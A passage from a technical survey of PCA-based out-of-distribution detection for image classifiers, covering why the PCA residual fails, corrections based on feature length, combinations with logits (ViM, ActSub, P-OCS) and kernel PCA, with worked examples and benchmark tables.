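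A single global subspace also leaves more room for improvement on larger datasets. Pröll and Hegenbart fitted one to four normal images per category on three datasets, using the same DINOv2 features for each. Average AUROC was 97.7% on MVTec AD, 94.8% on VisA and 91.7% on Real-IAD, which has about 150,000 images in 30 categories. Replacing the global subspace with many local ones raised AUROC by 0.9 points on MVTec AD and by about 1.4 on each of the other two.

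## Why the PCA residual can fail, and how to correct it

The PCA residual finds defects in manufactured objects and separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, but it can fail almost completely on a larger classifier. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the residual at the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, along with results for the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score.

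| OOD set | PCA residual, FPR95 | PCA residual, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.5% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 90.0% |
| SUN | 98.0% | 44.9% | 42.4% | 85.9% |
| Places | 98.0% | 45.2% | 41.8% | 82.9% |
| Textures | 46.2% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Average | 84.4% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On SUN and Places, the residual does worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because it would turn the 87.8% on Textures into 12.2%.

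Flaws in the test sets explain only part of the failure. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that many of the SUN and Places images in these tests are indistinguishable from ID images. Such images would bring any detector's performance closer to 50%. But the energy score still reaches 85.9% on SUN, so most of the failure must come from the residual itself.

### Length and angle

In 2023, Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explained the failure by splitting the residual into two factors. The centred feature vector $h - \mu$, its projection onto the principal subspace and its residual form a right-angled triangle, with $h - \mu$ as the longest side. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h - \mu$ and the projection, then

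$$r(h) = \lVert h - \mu \rVert \, \sin\theta$$

The argument for subspace detection is based only on the angle between a feature vector and the subspace. ID vectors lie close to the subspace, so their angles should be small, while OOD vectors can point elsewhere. Guan and colleagues kept 256 of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50 and plotted both factors of the residual, angle and length, for ImageNet-1K and the four OOD sets. The OOD vectors tended to have larger angles but also to be shorter. These differences largely cancelled when the factors were multiplied, so the residuals of ID and OOD images overlapped.

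For example, suppose the mean is zero. An ID vector of length 20 whose angle to the principal subspace has a sine of 0.3 has a residual of 6. An OOD vector of length 10 with a sine of 0.5 has a residual of 5, so it scores as more in-distribution than the ID vector despite its larger angle. Dividing each residual by the vector's length gives 0.3 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly. The residual ranks such a pair wrongly whenever the ratio of the lengths (here 2) is greater than the ratio of the sines (here about 1.67).

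Guan and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference in length. The average squared length of a centred vector is a sum over its entries. For OOD data, each entry contributes its variance and the squared gap between the OOD and ID means:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}} \lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[ \operatorname{Var}_{\text{OOD}}(h_i) + (\mu_{\text{OOD},i} - \mu_i)^2 \right]$$

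The entries do not follow a normal distribution. Most convolutional networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and this leaves each entry with many small values and a long upper tail. Guan and colleagues therefore used a skewed version of the normal distribution, whose variance depends on how skewed it is. They chose the skewness that gave the lowest possible variance for ID data and the highest possible variance for OOD data. The ID figure was still the largest:

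| Dataset | Bound on average squared length |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (ID) | at least 393.2 |
| Textures | at most 388.2 |
| iNaturalist | at most 370.0 |
| SUN | at most 335.1 |
| Places | at most 333.8 |

The correction for skewness was not strictly necessary, since the average squared length can be computed directly from a sample from any distribution. But the bounds fit the detection results. Textures is closest to ImageNet-1K in length and is the only set on which the plain residual works well. SUN and Places have the lowest bounds and the lowest AUROC.

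Guan and colleagues show that OOD vectors are shorter because their entries vary less, but they leave why the entries vary less to future work. Without an answer, nobody can predict which networks or OOD data will show the imbalance.

### Whether centring causes the failure

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an extended version of their study. PCA subtracts the ID mean from every new vector because the detector cannot know the OOD mean. If OOD vectors differ in length from ID vectors, the two means are some distance apart. Subtracting the ID mean then leaves the OOD vectors off-centre, which makes their projections misleading. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network with LSUN and Places365 as OOD data, dividing every vector by its length brought the two means closer together and separated the ID and OOD reconstruction errors.

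Both explanations start from the same imbalance in length, and both predict that length normalisation will help. They disagree about what the wrong centre does to the residual. Let $\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}$ be the covariance of the OOD vectors. Their average squared residual is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\, r(h)^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(U_\perp^\top \Sigma_{\text{OOD}} U_\perp\right) + \lVert U_\perp^\top (\mu_{\text{OOD}} - \mu) \rVert^2$$

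The first term is the variance of the OOD vectors in the discarded directions. The second comes from the gap between the means and can't be negative, so using the ID mean can't lower the average squared residual of OOD data. Any increase should make OOD inputs easier to detect. Short OOD vectors can explain why OOD residuals are too small, but centring can't.

The smaller gap between the means after normalisation is also not enough to show that normalisation brought the datasets closer together. Dividing vectors of length 20 by their length shrinks every distance between them by a factor of 20, including the spread within each dataset, so the gap would have to shrink by a larger factor than the spread.

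### Removing the effect of length

Guan and colleagues correct the residual by dividing it by the length of the feature vector:

$$r_{\text{reg}}(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{\lVert h - \mu \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \, \sin\theta$$

They call this the regularised reconstruction error. It equals $\sin\theta$ exactly only when the mean is zero, because the numerator uses the centred vector and the denominator does not. The extra factor is at least $\lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert h \rVert - 1$, so it becomes large for vectors much shorter than the mean. The corrected score therefore depends on the vector's length as well as its angle. This probably helps when OOD vectors are short, but makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from the subspace.

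On its own, the corrected error tended to be lower for ImageNet-1K than for each OOD set, but Guan and colleagues describe the separation as weak.

A detector can also normalise the vectors before it fits the subspace. It replaces every $h$ with $h / \lVert h \rVert$, then computes the mean, the covariance and the principal directions from the normalised vectors. The fitted directions can change as well, since long training vectors no longer dominate the covariance. This is equivalent to kernel PCA with a cosine kernel. In their 2024 experiments, Fang and colleagues compared it with plain PCA on the same ResNet-50:

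| OOD set | Plain PCA, AUROC | PCA after length normalisation, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 52.0% | 83.4% |
| SUN | 44.9% | 79.9% |
| Places | 45.2% | 73.8% |
| Textures | 87.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 57.5% | 83.9% |

The average rose by 26 percentage points, which is the best evidence that length causes most of the failure. The smallest gain was on Textures, where the lengths were already similar. Even so, the corrected detector only roughly matched the energy score. Both had an FPR95 of 58.4%, and the energy score had a higher AUROC on every set except Textures.

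#### NECO

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measure the part of the vector inside the subspace instead of the part outside it. With the sign reversed so that higher values are more unusual, their score is

$$s_{\text{NECO}}(h) = -\frac{\lVert U_q^\top h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

When the mean is zero, the fraction is $\cos\theta$ and the regularised error is $\sin\theta$. Their squares add up to 1, so they rank inputs identically. In the example above, the ID vector has a cosine of 0.95 and the OOD vector has a cosine of 0.87.

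The two scores can disagree when the features have a nonzero mean, because the NECO formula does not centre the vector. Suppose the ID features vary in a horizontal plane ten units above the origin. PCA on the centred data finds the two horizontal directions. A typical ID vector points mostly upwards, so its uncentred projection onto those directions is short, and the resulting low NECO ratio marks it as unusual. The ratio works best when the principal directions also capture most of the mean.

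We can expect OOD vectors to have a small ratio because of neural collapse, a regular arrangement of class means that can emerge late in training. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, saving checkpoints at intervals. At each checkpoint, they measured the cosine of the angle between every ID class mean and the overall mean of an OOD set, either CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The average absolute cosine stayed low and moved towards zero as training continued, so the OOD mean became nearly perpendicular to the class means.

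Individual OOD vectors may not be perpendicular to a class mean even when their average is. Some could point towards the class mean and others away from it, so that their components along it cancel. This can't happen in a ResNet-18, because its ReLU features are never negative. A vision transformer's features can be negative, so a perpendicular average is less informative there.

#### Length normalisation for the Mahalanobis distance

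The Mahalanobis distance failed on the same three datasets as the PCA residual, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) applies a similar correction to it. The detector replaces each vector $h$ with $h / \lVert h \rVert$ before it estimates the class means and the shared covariance, and otherwise works as before.

Without this step, the distance is often strongly correlated with feature length, and the detector misses OOD inputs with short vectors. The zero vector is an extreme example. Its squared distance from class $c$ is $\mu_c^\top \Sigma_{\text{shared}}^{-1} \mu_c$. The average squared distance of ID training vectors from their own class mean equals the number of dimensions, which is 2,048 for a ResNet-50. If the zero vector's squared distance is less than 2,048 for any class, the detector rates it as more typical than the average training image, although it contains no information about the picture.

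Normalisation weakened the correlation with length in the paper's experiments, and the detector detected short OOD vectors that the plain distance had missed. Normalisation also made the features fit the assumed Gaussian distribution more closely.

The size of the gain from normalisation depends on the network. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, where the plain distance already worked well, Fang and colleagues report that normalisation raised average AUROC from 90.7% to 91.3% and lowered FPR95 from 43.2% to 40.3%. For a ResNet-50, they report an AUROC of 90.3% with normalisation and 55.5% with the plain distance, but those two figures come from networks trained in different ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of normalisation alone.

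### Combining the residual with the logits

Length normalisation removes a source of error, but it also discards useful information, because a short feature vector is a sign of OOD data. The logits can supply that information. Since $z = Wh + b$, a longer feature vector $h$ in the same direction usually produces larger logits, and the energy score reflects their overall level. The angle and the energy therefore measure partly different things, which is a reason to combine them.

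#### Multiplying the two scores

Guan and colleagues multiply the energy by one minus the regularised error:

$$s(x) = (1 - r_{\text{reg}}(h)) \cdot s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The energy is normally negative, so a larger error moves the product towards zero and raises the OOD score. For example, two inputs with an energy of −10 and regularised errors of 0.3 and 0.5 get scores of −7 and −5. Multiplying the two scores also means that no separate weight is needed to balance them.

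They tried the same factor with three other detectors on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50: the softmax baseline; ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits; and BATS, which restricts features to their typical range.

| Partner score | AUROC alone | AUROC with PCA factor | FPR95 alone | FPR95 with PCA factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.0% | 84.6% | 67.0% | 62.7% |
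| Energy | 86.2% | 88.8% | 58.4% | 49.5% |
| BATS | 90.7% | 92.6% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| ReAct | 93.0% | 95.8% | 31.4% | 18.7% |

The best AUROC, 95.8%, is due more to ReAct than to PCA. ReAct alone reaches 93.0%, and adding the PCA subspace raises this by 2.8 points. The addition is still useful, especially for FPR95, which falls by about two fifths. More than half of the AUROC gain comes from Textures, where AUROC rises from 89.8% to 96.0%. The gain on each of the other three datasets is less than two points.

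The Textures dataset may exaggerate the difference between detectors. Wang and colleagues warn that a particular method can easily exploit a test set with one narrow theme. When they compared nine detectors on BiT, a large ResNet-style network, the best one beat the average by 10.5 points on Textures, 6.1 on iNaturalist, and 5.6 on OpenImage-O, a more varied set of 17,632 images that people had checked one by one. Wang and colleagues also found images in the "bubbly" texture category that overlap with the ImageNet-1K class "bubble".

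Adding the PCA factor to another detection method sometimes worsens its results. On a MobileNet-v2, a smaller convolutional network, adding it to BATS lowered AUROC on iNaturalist from 91.5% to 90.9% and raised FPR95 on Places from 64.5% to 66.4%. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adding it to the energy score improved average AUROC from 93.9% to 94.9% but raised FPR95 from 24.7% to 25.2%.

The highest CIFAR-10 result for the same network depends even more on the method with which Guan and colleagues combined their factor. That method, LogitNorm, trains the classifier with normalised logits. It had an average AUROC of 97.3% alone and 97.6% with the factor. Changes on individual datasets were larger and went in both directions. FPR95 fell from 17.4% to 11.2% on SVHN and from 31.5% to 22.1% on Textures, but rose from 11.0% to 13.7% on the resized version of LSUN.

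With CIFAR-100 as ID data and ReAct as the partner, the differences were larger. FPR95 fell from 43.1% to 24.8% on SVHN but rose from 70.8% to 79.8% on Places365. The average over seven OOD sets still improved, from 51.1% to 43.6%. Someone who expects a particular kind of OOD input should therefore check the result on the most similar dataset before relying on the average.

The number of directions mattered less than the choice of score to combine with the PCA factor. Guan and colleagues usually kept about 90% of the variance. Performance declined only slowly when they kept less, and the detector still worked well at 70%. The main open question is whether the subspace is needed at all, because the PCA factor also depends on feature length. Multiplying the energy by a function of length alone would test this, but their experiments do not include that comparison.

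In 2024, Fang and colleagues repeated the combinations with PCA fitted to normalised vectors. On the ResNet-50, their version achieved an AUROC of 89.4% with the energy score, compared with 88.8% for the version by Guan and colleagues. With ReAct, it achieved 95.5%, compared with 95.8%. Dividing by length before or after fitting the subspace therefore makes little difference once the detector also uses the logits.

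#### ViM

Wang and colleagues had already combined the residual with the logits in 2022, but by addition and without dividing by length. Their detector, ViM (virtual-logit matching), treats the residual as the logit of an extra class that stands for unfamiliar inputs. It works in four steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to $o = -W^{+} b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the classifier's weight matrix. This removes the constant $b$ from the formula for the logits.
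2. Find the principal directions of the ID vectors around this origin, and compute the length $r_o(h)$ of each vector's residual.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that its average over training images equals the average largest logit.
4. Add $\alpha r_o(h)$ to the list of logits, apply softmax, and use the probability of the extra class as the OOD score.

The scaling in step 3 is necessary because softmax is very sensitive to the size of its inputs. Without it, a small residual would have almost no effect next to a large logit. The final probability is

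$$s_{\text{prob}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r_o(h)}}{e^{\alpha r_o(h)} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Applying an increasing function to a score does not change how it ranks inputs. Taking the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, turns this probability into a simple sum:

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha \, r_o(h) + s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Short OOD vectors can weaken ViM because it adds the scaled residual to the energy. Suppose the ID and OOD vectors from the earlier example have energies of −12 and −8, and that $\alpha = 2$. The ID input scores 2 × 6 − 12 = 0, and the OOD input scores 2 × 5 − 8 = 2. ViM still ranks them correctly, with probabilities of 50% and 88% for the extra class, but the energies alone differ by 4, so adding the residual halves the gap.

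The effect also appears in real data. Guan and colleagues report AUROC on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 for the energy score, ViM and their own product:

| OOD set | Energy | ViM | Energy × PCA factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.0% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| SUN | 85.9% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| Places | 82.9% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Textures | 86.0% | 96.7% | 92.6% |
| Average | 86.2% | 85.8% | 88.8% |

ViM improved on the energy score by almost 11 points on Textures, but was between three and five points worse on the other sets, where the plain PCA residual fails. ViM does not subtract the ID mean, so these results are also evidence against centring being the main cause. The two combined scores differ in other ways, including the number of directions they keep, so the table does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

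ViM trailed by more on a MobileNet-v2, where it averaged 77.2%, compared with 84.9% for the energy score. ViM did much better on the BiT network in the original paper, where its average AUROC over four OOD sets was 90.9%, about four points higher than the best competing method. How well an uncorrected residual works therefore depends heavily on the network.

### Choosing directions from the classifier's weights

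PCA discards directions in which the ID features vary little. A detector can instead discard directions that have little effect on the classifier's output. The final-layer weight matrix $W$ of an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so its null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the logits, has at least 1,048 dimensions.

An earlier method, NuSA (null space analysis), used the null space to detect OOD data. According to Wang and colleagues, it scores each vector by its angle to the directions that affect the logits. Its designers showed that they could alter an image drastically while keeping the change in its features almost entirely within the null space. The altered image didn't look like any ID image, but the classifier remained confident. On the BiT network, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures.

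In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Zöngür, Hesse and Roth extend this idea to directions with a small effect. They apply a singular value decomposition to the weights to get perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each one changes the logits. The first $k$ directions form the "decisive" subspace, and the rest form the "insignificant" one. They choose $k$ so that the two parts of a training vector have nearly the same length on average.

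They argue for using the insignificant part because training hardly affects it. The training loss pushes all features, including those of OOD inputs, towards the directions that separate the known classes. It has little influence on directions that barely change the output, so the features along them should behave more like those of a random network and still carry information about the input.

The detector compares the insignificant part of a new vector with the insignificant parts of vectors from a random tenth of the training set. It averages the cosine similarity to the closest matches and treats a low average as a sign of OOD data. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the score avoids the plain residual's problem.

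#### A direction that PCA keeps

Moving a feature vector along the direction $p = W^{+}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, raises every logit by the same amount and so leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Zöngür and colleagues found that this direction almost perfectly matches the one with the smallest nonzero effect in the decomposition of the weights. But in the PCA of the training features, it aligns with several high-variance directions, most closely the first. A PCA detector therefore keeps this direction in the principal subspace, where it can't contribute to the residual.

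They measured how much this matters by applying the same cosine score to four choices of discarded directions. Both PCA versions kept 512 directions, which carry 95% of the variance. The near-OOD sets were NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Discarded directions | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 64.1% | 71.6% |
| PCA residual with the softmax-invariant direction added | 65.7% | 90.6% |
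| Null space of the weights | 66.4% | 92.2% |
| Insignificant directions of the weights | 67.5% | 92.7% |

Moving one direction into the discarded part raised far-OOD AUROC by 19 points, so a direction with high variance on ID data can still be useful for detection. This weakness of PCA is separate from the imbalance in length, because all four rows already use a score that ignores length.

On near-OOD data, the cosine score reached only 67.5% on the insignificant part, less than the 71.8% it reached on the whole vector. Near-OOD images seem to differ from ID images mainly in directions that the classifier uses.

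#### What the weight-based score adds

The full detector, ActSub, combines a score from the insignificant part with an energy score from the decisive part. Before computing the energy score, it rescales the decisive part with SCALE, a method that makes ID and OOD energies easier to separate. A tuned exponent sets the balance between the two scores.

| Detector (ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50) | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
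|---|---|---|
| SCALE on the whole vector | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| ActSub: both parts, directions from the weights | 84.2% | 97.0% |
| Both parts, directions from PCA | 80.4% | 96.2% |

The gain on near-OOD data comes from removing the insignificant directions before applying SCALE. Adding the score from those directions slightly reduces near-OOD AUROC but recovers the far-OOD AUROC lost by removing them. Compared with SCALE alone, the complete method gains 2.9 points on near-OOD data and only 0.4 on far-OOD data. With PCA directions, the combination is slightly worse than SCALE alone on both kinds of data. The large far-OOD advantage over PCA in the earlier table almost disappears here because SCALE already detects most of the same inputs.

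The gain is larger when the insignificant score is combined with a weaker score. On the four usual OOD sets, multiplying the plain energy by the insignificant score raised average AUROC from 86.2% to 92.9%, compared with 88.8% for the PCA factor of Guan and colleagues. However, the detector must store features from a tenth of the training images and search them for each new input. It also needs a linear classifier as the last layer.

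The insignificant part is less reliable on its own with some networks. With a MobileNet-v2, its AUROC was 96.4% on Textures but 64.8% on Places. The complete detector averaged 95.4% over the four sets, and the decisive part alone averaged 95.0%.

### Perturbing the discarded part

P-OCS, the method in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), keeps the PCA subspace but changes how it scores the residual. It applies a random transformation to the part of the centred vector outside the subspace, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how far the vector moves. The transformation is

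$$A = \left[(1 - \varepsilon) I + \varepsilon Q\right] D$$

where $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $D$ is a random diagonal matrix and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the perturbation. Repeating the step and adding up the movements gives the score, although the paper finds that one step is enough. Subtracting the original vector from the perturbed one shows what a single step measures:

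$$s(h) = \lVert (A - I)\, U_\perp^\top (h - \mu) \rVert$$

This is the length of the residual after a random linear transformation. The perturbation gives some discarded directions more weight than others, but the weights are random and don't depend on ID data. It also doesn't correct for feature length, so for any given $A$, doubling the length of the centred vector doubles its score. P-OCS should therefore have the same problem with short OOD vectors as the plain residual.

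The published results look far better than this analysis suggests. With a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, P-OCS reached an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on a set of skin-disease photographs. The paper also reports that P-OCS beat three versions of ReAct on ImageNet-1K, including with a ResNet-50.

The paper does not say whether the ID images in the test were separate from those used to fit the subspace. If they were the same images, their residuals would be too small and detection would look easier than it is. The ImageNet-1K comparison also leaves out the plain PCA residual, so it can't show whether the perturbation helps.

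The one comparison that might isolate the effect of the perturbation includes two figures that can't both be right. On the skin images, the version without the perturbation has a reported AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 42.0%. At that FPR95, 42% of OOD inputs score lower than about 5% of ID inputs, so at least 2.1% of OOD–ID pairs are in the wrong order and AUROC can't exceed 97.9%.

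## Fitting a curved subspace with kernel PCA

Dividing by length and adding the logits both improve the PCA residual, but the subspace stays flat. Kernel PCA can fit a curved one by mapping each feature vector into a larger space with a fixed nonlinear function and then running ordinary PCA there. A flat subspace of the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original feature space.

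### A circle and its centre

Suppose the ID features have two entries, $x$ and $y$, and lie evenly around the unit circle. They vary equally in all directions, so PCA has to keep two directions to describe them, and every point in the plane then has a residual of zero. The centre (0, 0) is therefore classified as ID, although it is one unit from every training point. The Mahalanobis distance also fails to detect the centre, because the centre is the mean of the data and so has a distance of zero, lower than that of any ID point.

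Now map each point to three numbers:

$$\Phi(x, y) = (x^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,xy,\ y^2)$$

On the circle, $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, so the first and third numbers always add up to 1 and the mapped points lie in a plane. PCA in the mapped space finds this plane, because the mapped points have a variance of 1/4 in each of two directions within it and no variance perpendicular to it. The distance of any mapped point from the plane is

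$$r = \frac{|x^2 + y^2 - 1|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This error is 0 on the circle and positive everywhere else. It is 0.71 at the centre, 0.53 at (0.5, 0) and 2.12 at (2, 0). The flat model in three dimensions therefore acts as a curved model in two dimensions.

The example works because the map contains the squares that define a circle. For real features, nobody knows in advance which products matter, and computing all of them takes a lot of computation. A vector with 2,048 entries has 2,098,176 squares and pairwise products.

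### The procedure step by step

A kernel function makes it unnecessary to write out the mapped vectors. It computes their inner product directly from the original vectors:

$$k(a, b) = \Phi(a)^\top \Phi(b)$$

For the map above, $k(a, b) = (a^\top b)^2$. PCA can run entirely on inner products, so the values of $k$ are all it needs. With $n$ training vectors, the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the kernel matrix $K$, an $n \times n$ table with entries $K_{ij} = k(h_i, h_j)$.
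2. Centre it, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean from the mapped vectors:
$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_r K_{ir} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_r K_{rj} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r,s} K_{rs}$$
3. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $\tilde K$, each of length one. Their eigenvalues are $n\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the mapped vectors along direction $j$.
4. Rescale each eigenvector to $\alpha_j = v_j / \sqrt{n\lambda_j}$.
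5. Project a new vector $h$ onto the first $q$ directions, using kernel values $\tilde k(h_i, h)$ centred in the same way:
$$t_j(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ji}\, \tilde k(h_i, h)$$

Hoffmann (2005) derives the centring formula by expanding the inner product of two centred vectors. The rescaling in step 4 follows from a normalisation rule in the same thesis. Each direction in the mapped space is a weighted sum of the mapped training vectors. With weights $v_j$, its squared length would be $n\lambda_j$, so dividing the weights by $\sqrt{n\lambda_j}$ gives it length one.

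Four training points on the circle, at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, are enough to try this by hand. The kernel $(a^\top b)^2$ gives

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ are 1 and the other two are 0. Dividing the nonzero eigenvalues by $n = 4$ gives a variance of 1/4 along each of two directions, as on the full circle. The point (0.5, 0) has coordinates 0.18 and 0 along these directions, and both coordinates of the centre are 0.

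### Two different reconstruction errors

Papers on kernel PCA use "reconstruction error" for both a distance in the mapped space and a distance in the original feature space. The two distances can rank inputs differently, so results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

#### Distance in the mapped space

The mapped-space error is the distance from the mapped vector to the principal subspace. As with PCA, its square is the squared distance from the mean minus the squared projections:

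$$r_{\text{map}}(h)^2 = \tilde k(h, h) - \sum_{j=1}^{q} t_j(h)^2$$

where

$$\tilde k(h, h) = k(h, h) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i k(h, h_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}$$

For the centre of the circle, $\tilde k(h, h)$ is 0.5 and the projections are zero, so the error is $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. For (0.5, 0), the error is $\sqrt{0.3125 - 0.03125} = 0.53$. Both errors match the distances from the plane, although the calculation never uses $\Phi$.

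*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (Hoffmann, 2007) proposed this error as a measure of novelty and tested it on two-dimensional shapes, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cells. PyOD, an open-source library for outlier detection, includes an implementation.

The usual kernel for this purpose is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a, b) = e^{-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2}$$

The kernel is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $\gamma$ makes it narrower. If the detector keeps no directions, the squared error is a constant minus twice the average kernel value between $h$ and the training vectors. Hoffmann points out that this average is proportional to a Parzen density estimate, a standard measure of how crowded the training data are around a point. Kernel PCA therefore extends density estimation by subtracting the projections. On a two-dimensional test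 shape made of a ring, a line and a square, Hoffmann found that keeping 40 directions raised a measure of how well the score fitted the shape from 68.2% to 93.7%.

With a Gaussian kernel, this error also detects some inputs that the PCA residual misses. *Monitoring Statistics and Tuning of KPCA* (Tan et al., 2020) shows that PCA's squared error responds only to anomalies in the discarded directions, while the Gaussian version responds to all anomalies. A vector that lies in the flat subspace but far from all the training data has kernel values near zero, so its error is high. PCA needs a separate score for distance inside the subspace to detect such a vector.

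#### Distance to a pre-image

The other error is the distance $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert$ between the original feature vector $h$ and a pre-image $\hat h$, a feature vector whose mapped version $\Phi(\hat h)$ equals the projection. An exact pre-image usually does not exist, so *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1998) proposed ways to find approximate ones. For a Gaussian kernel, a common method starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the training vectors, where the weights depend on how close each vector is to the current guess.

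In the circle example, the two errors can differ. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same mapped vector, so either is an exact pre-image for (1, 0). An algorithm that returns (−1, 0) gives this ID point an error of 2, while its mapped-space error is 0. The centre's projection onto the plane, (0.5, 0, 0.5), has no exact pre-image, because $x^2$ and $y^2$ would both have to be 0.5 while $xy$ was 0. Every point at a distance of 0.71 from the centre is an equally good approximate pre-image.

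A Gaussian kernel maps different points to different vectors, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) no longer map to the same one. The two errors still differ far from the data, because the mapped vectors all have length one, which keeps the mapped-space error from exceeding $\sqrt{2}$, while the distance to a pre-image has no upper limit.

In 2020, Ndiour and colleagues used the pre-image error with a Gaussian kernel. They chose kernel PCA because it allows a direct comparison with PCA and takes less computation than other nonlinear methods. They tuned the kernel width and the number of directions on Tiny ImageNet, as they did for PCA. At the latest layer they tested, plain PCA had a higher AUROC than kernel PCA for all six pairs of ID and OOD datasets, by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The large gains from kernel PCA came at earlier layers. These results leave open whether the mapped-space error would have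 done better at the latest layer.

#### A formula that omits part of the error

Fang and colleagues give a third formula in their 2024 paper, for computing the mapped-space error from the kernel matrix. It takes the eigenvectors of $K$ with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $V_p$, and collects the kernel values between the new input and every training vector in a list $k_h$:

$$e(h) = \lVert V_p^\top k_h \rVert$$

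This does not equal $r_{\text{map}}(h)$. The formula omits the centring and the division by $\sqrt{n\lambda_j}$. Without that division, the step along each discarded direction is multiplied by $\sqrt{n\lambda_j}$, which shrinks the steps most in the directions where ID data vary least, where an unusual input should stand out. The formula also omits any part of the new mapped vector that no combination of training vectors can reproduce.

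At the centre of the circle, all four kernel values are 0, so the formula gives an error of 0, the lowest possible score, although the true distance is 0.71. Theiler and Grosklos (2016) identified a similar implicit projection in kernel RX, a kernel version of the Mahalanobis distance used on hyperspectral images.

The main detectors of Fang and colleagues do not use this formula, so their benchmark results are unaffected. The problem affects a side experiment on CIFAR-10, in which they fitted detectors to 5,000 training images and found that the kernel-matrix version performed worse than their approximations, so that result is weak evidence against exact kernel PCA. In the 2025 extension, Fang and colleagues use the same formula as the exact reference to check the accuracy of their approximations, so the close match they report doesn't show that the approximations are close to the true error.

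### A kernel for network features

Fang and colleagues chose their kernels by analysing a nearest-neighbour detector, which normalises feature vectors to length one and measures the distance to the closest training vector. Its success suggested that normalisation and distance both carry useful information. Their cosine kernel supplies the normalisation:

$$k_{\cos}(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

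The cosine kernel's feature map is $\Phi(h) = h / \lVert h \rVert$, so kernel PCA with this kernel is the same as the length-normalised PCA of the previous section. The cosine-Gaussian kernel also uses distance, by applying a Gaussian kernel to the normalised vectors.

For vectors of length one, squared distance depends only on the angle between them, since $\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2a^\top b$. The cosine-Gaussian kernel is therefore a function of the cosine, and it expands into a series:

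$$e^{-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2} = e^{-2\gamma} \left[ 1 + 2\gamma\, a^\top b + \frac{(2\gamma)^2}{2} (a^\top b)^2 + \cdots \right]$$

The term linear in $a^\top b$ is the cosine kernel. The next term is the kernel from the circle example, and the later ones correspond to products of three or more features. The width $\gamma$ sets the weight of the higher-order terms relative to the linear one.

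#### Very narrow and very wide kernels

When $\gamma$ is very large, the kernel is close to 0 for any two different vectors. Their mapped versions are then at right angles, and $K$ is close to the identity matrix. Every direction among the training vectors has the same variance, so PCA's choice of which directions to keep is arbitrary. A new input also has a kernel value near 0 with every training vector. Its projections are all zero, and its squared error is $1 + 1/n$ whether it is ID or OOD, so detection is no better than guessing.

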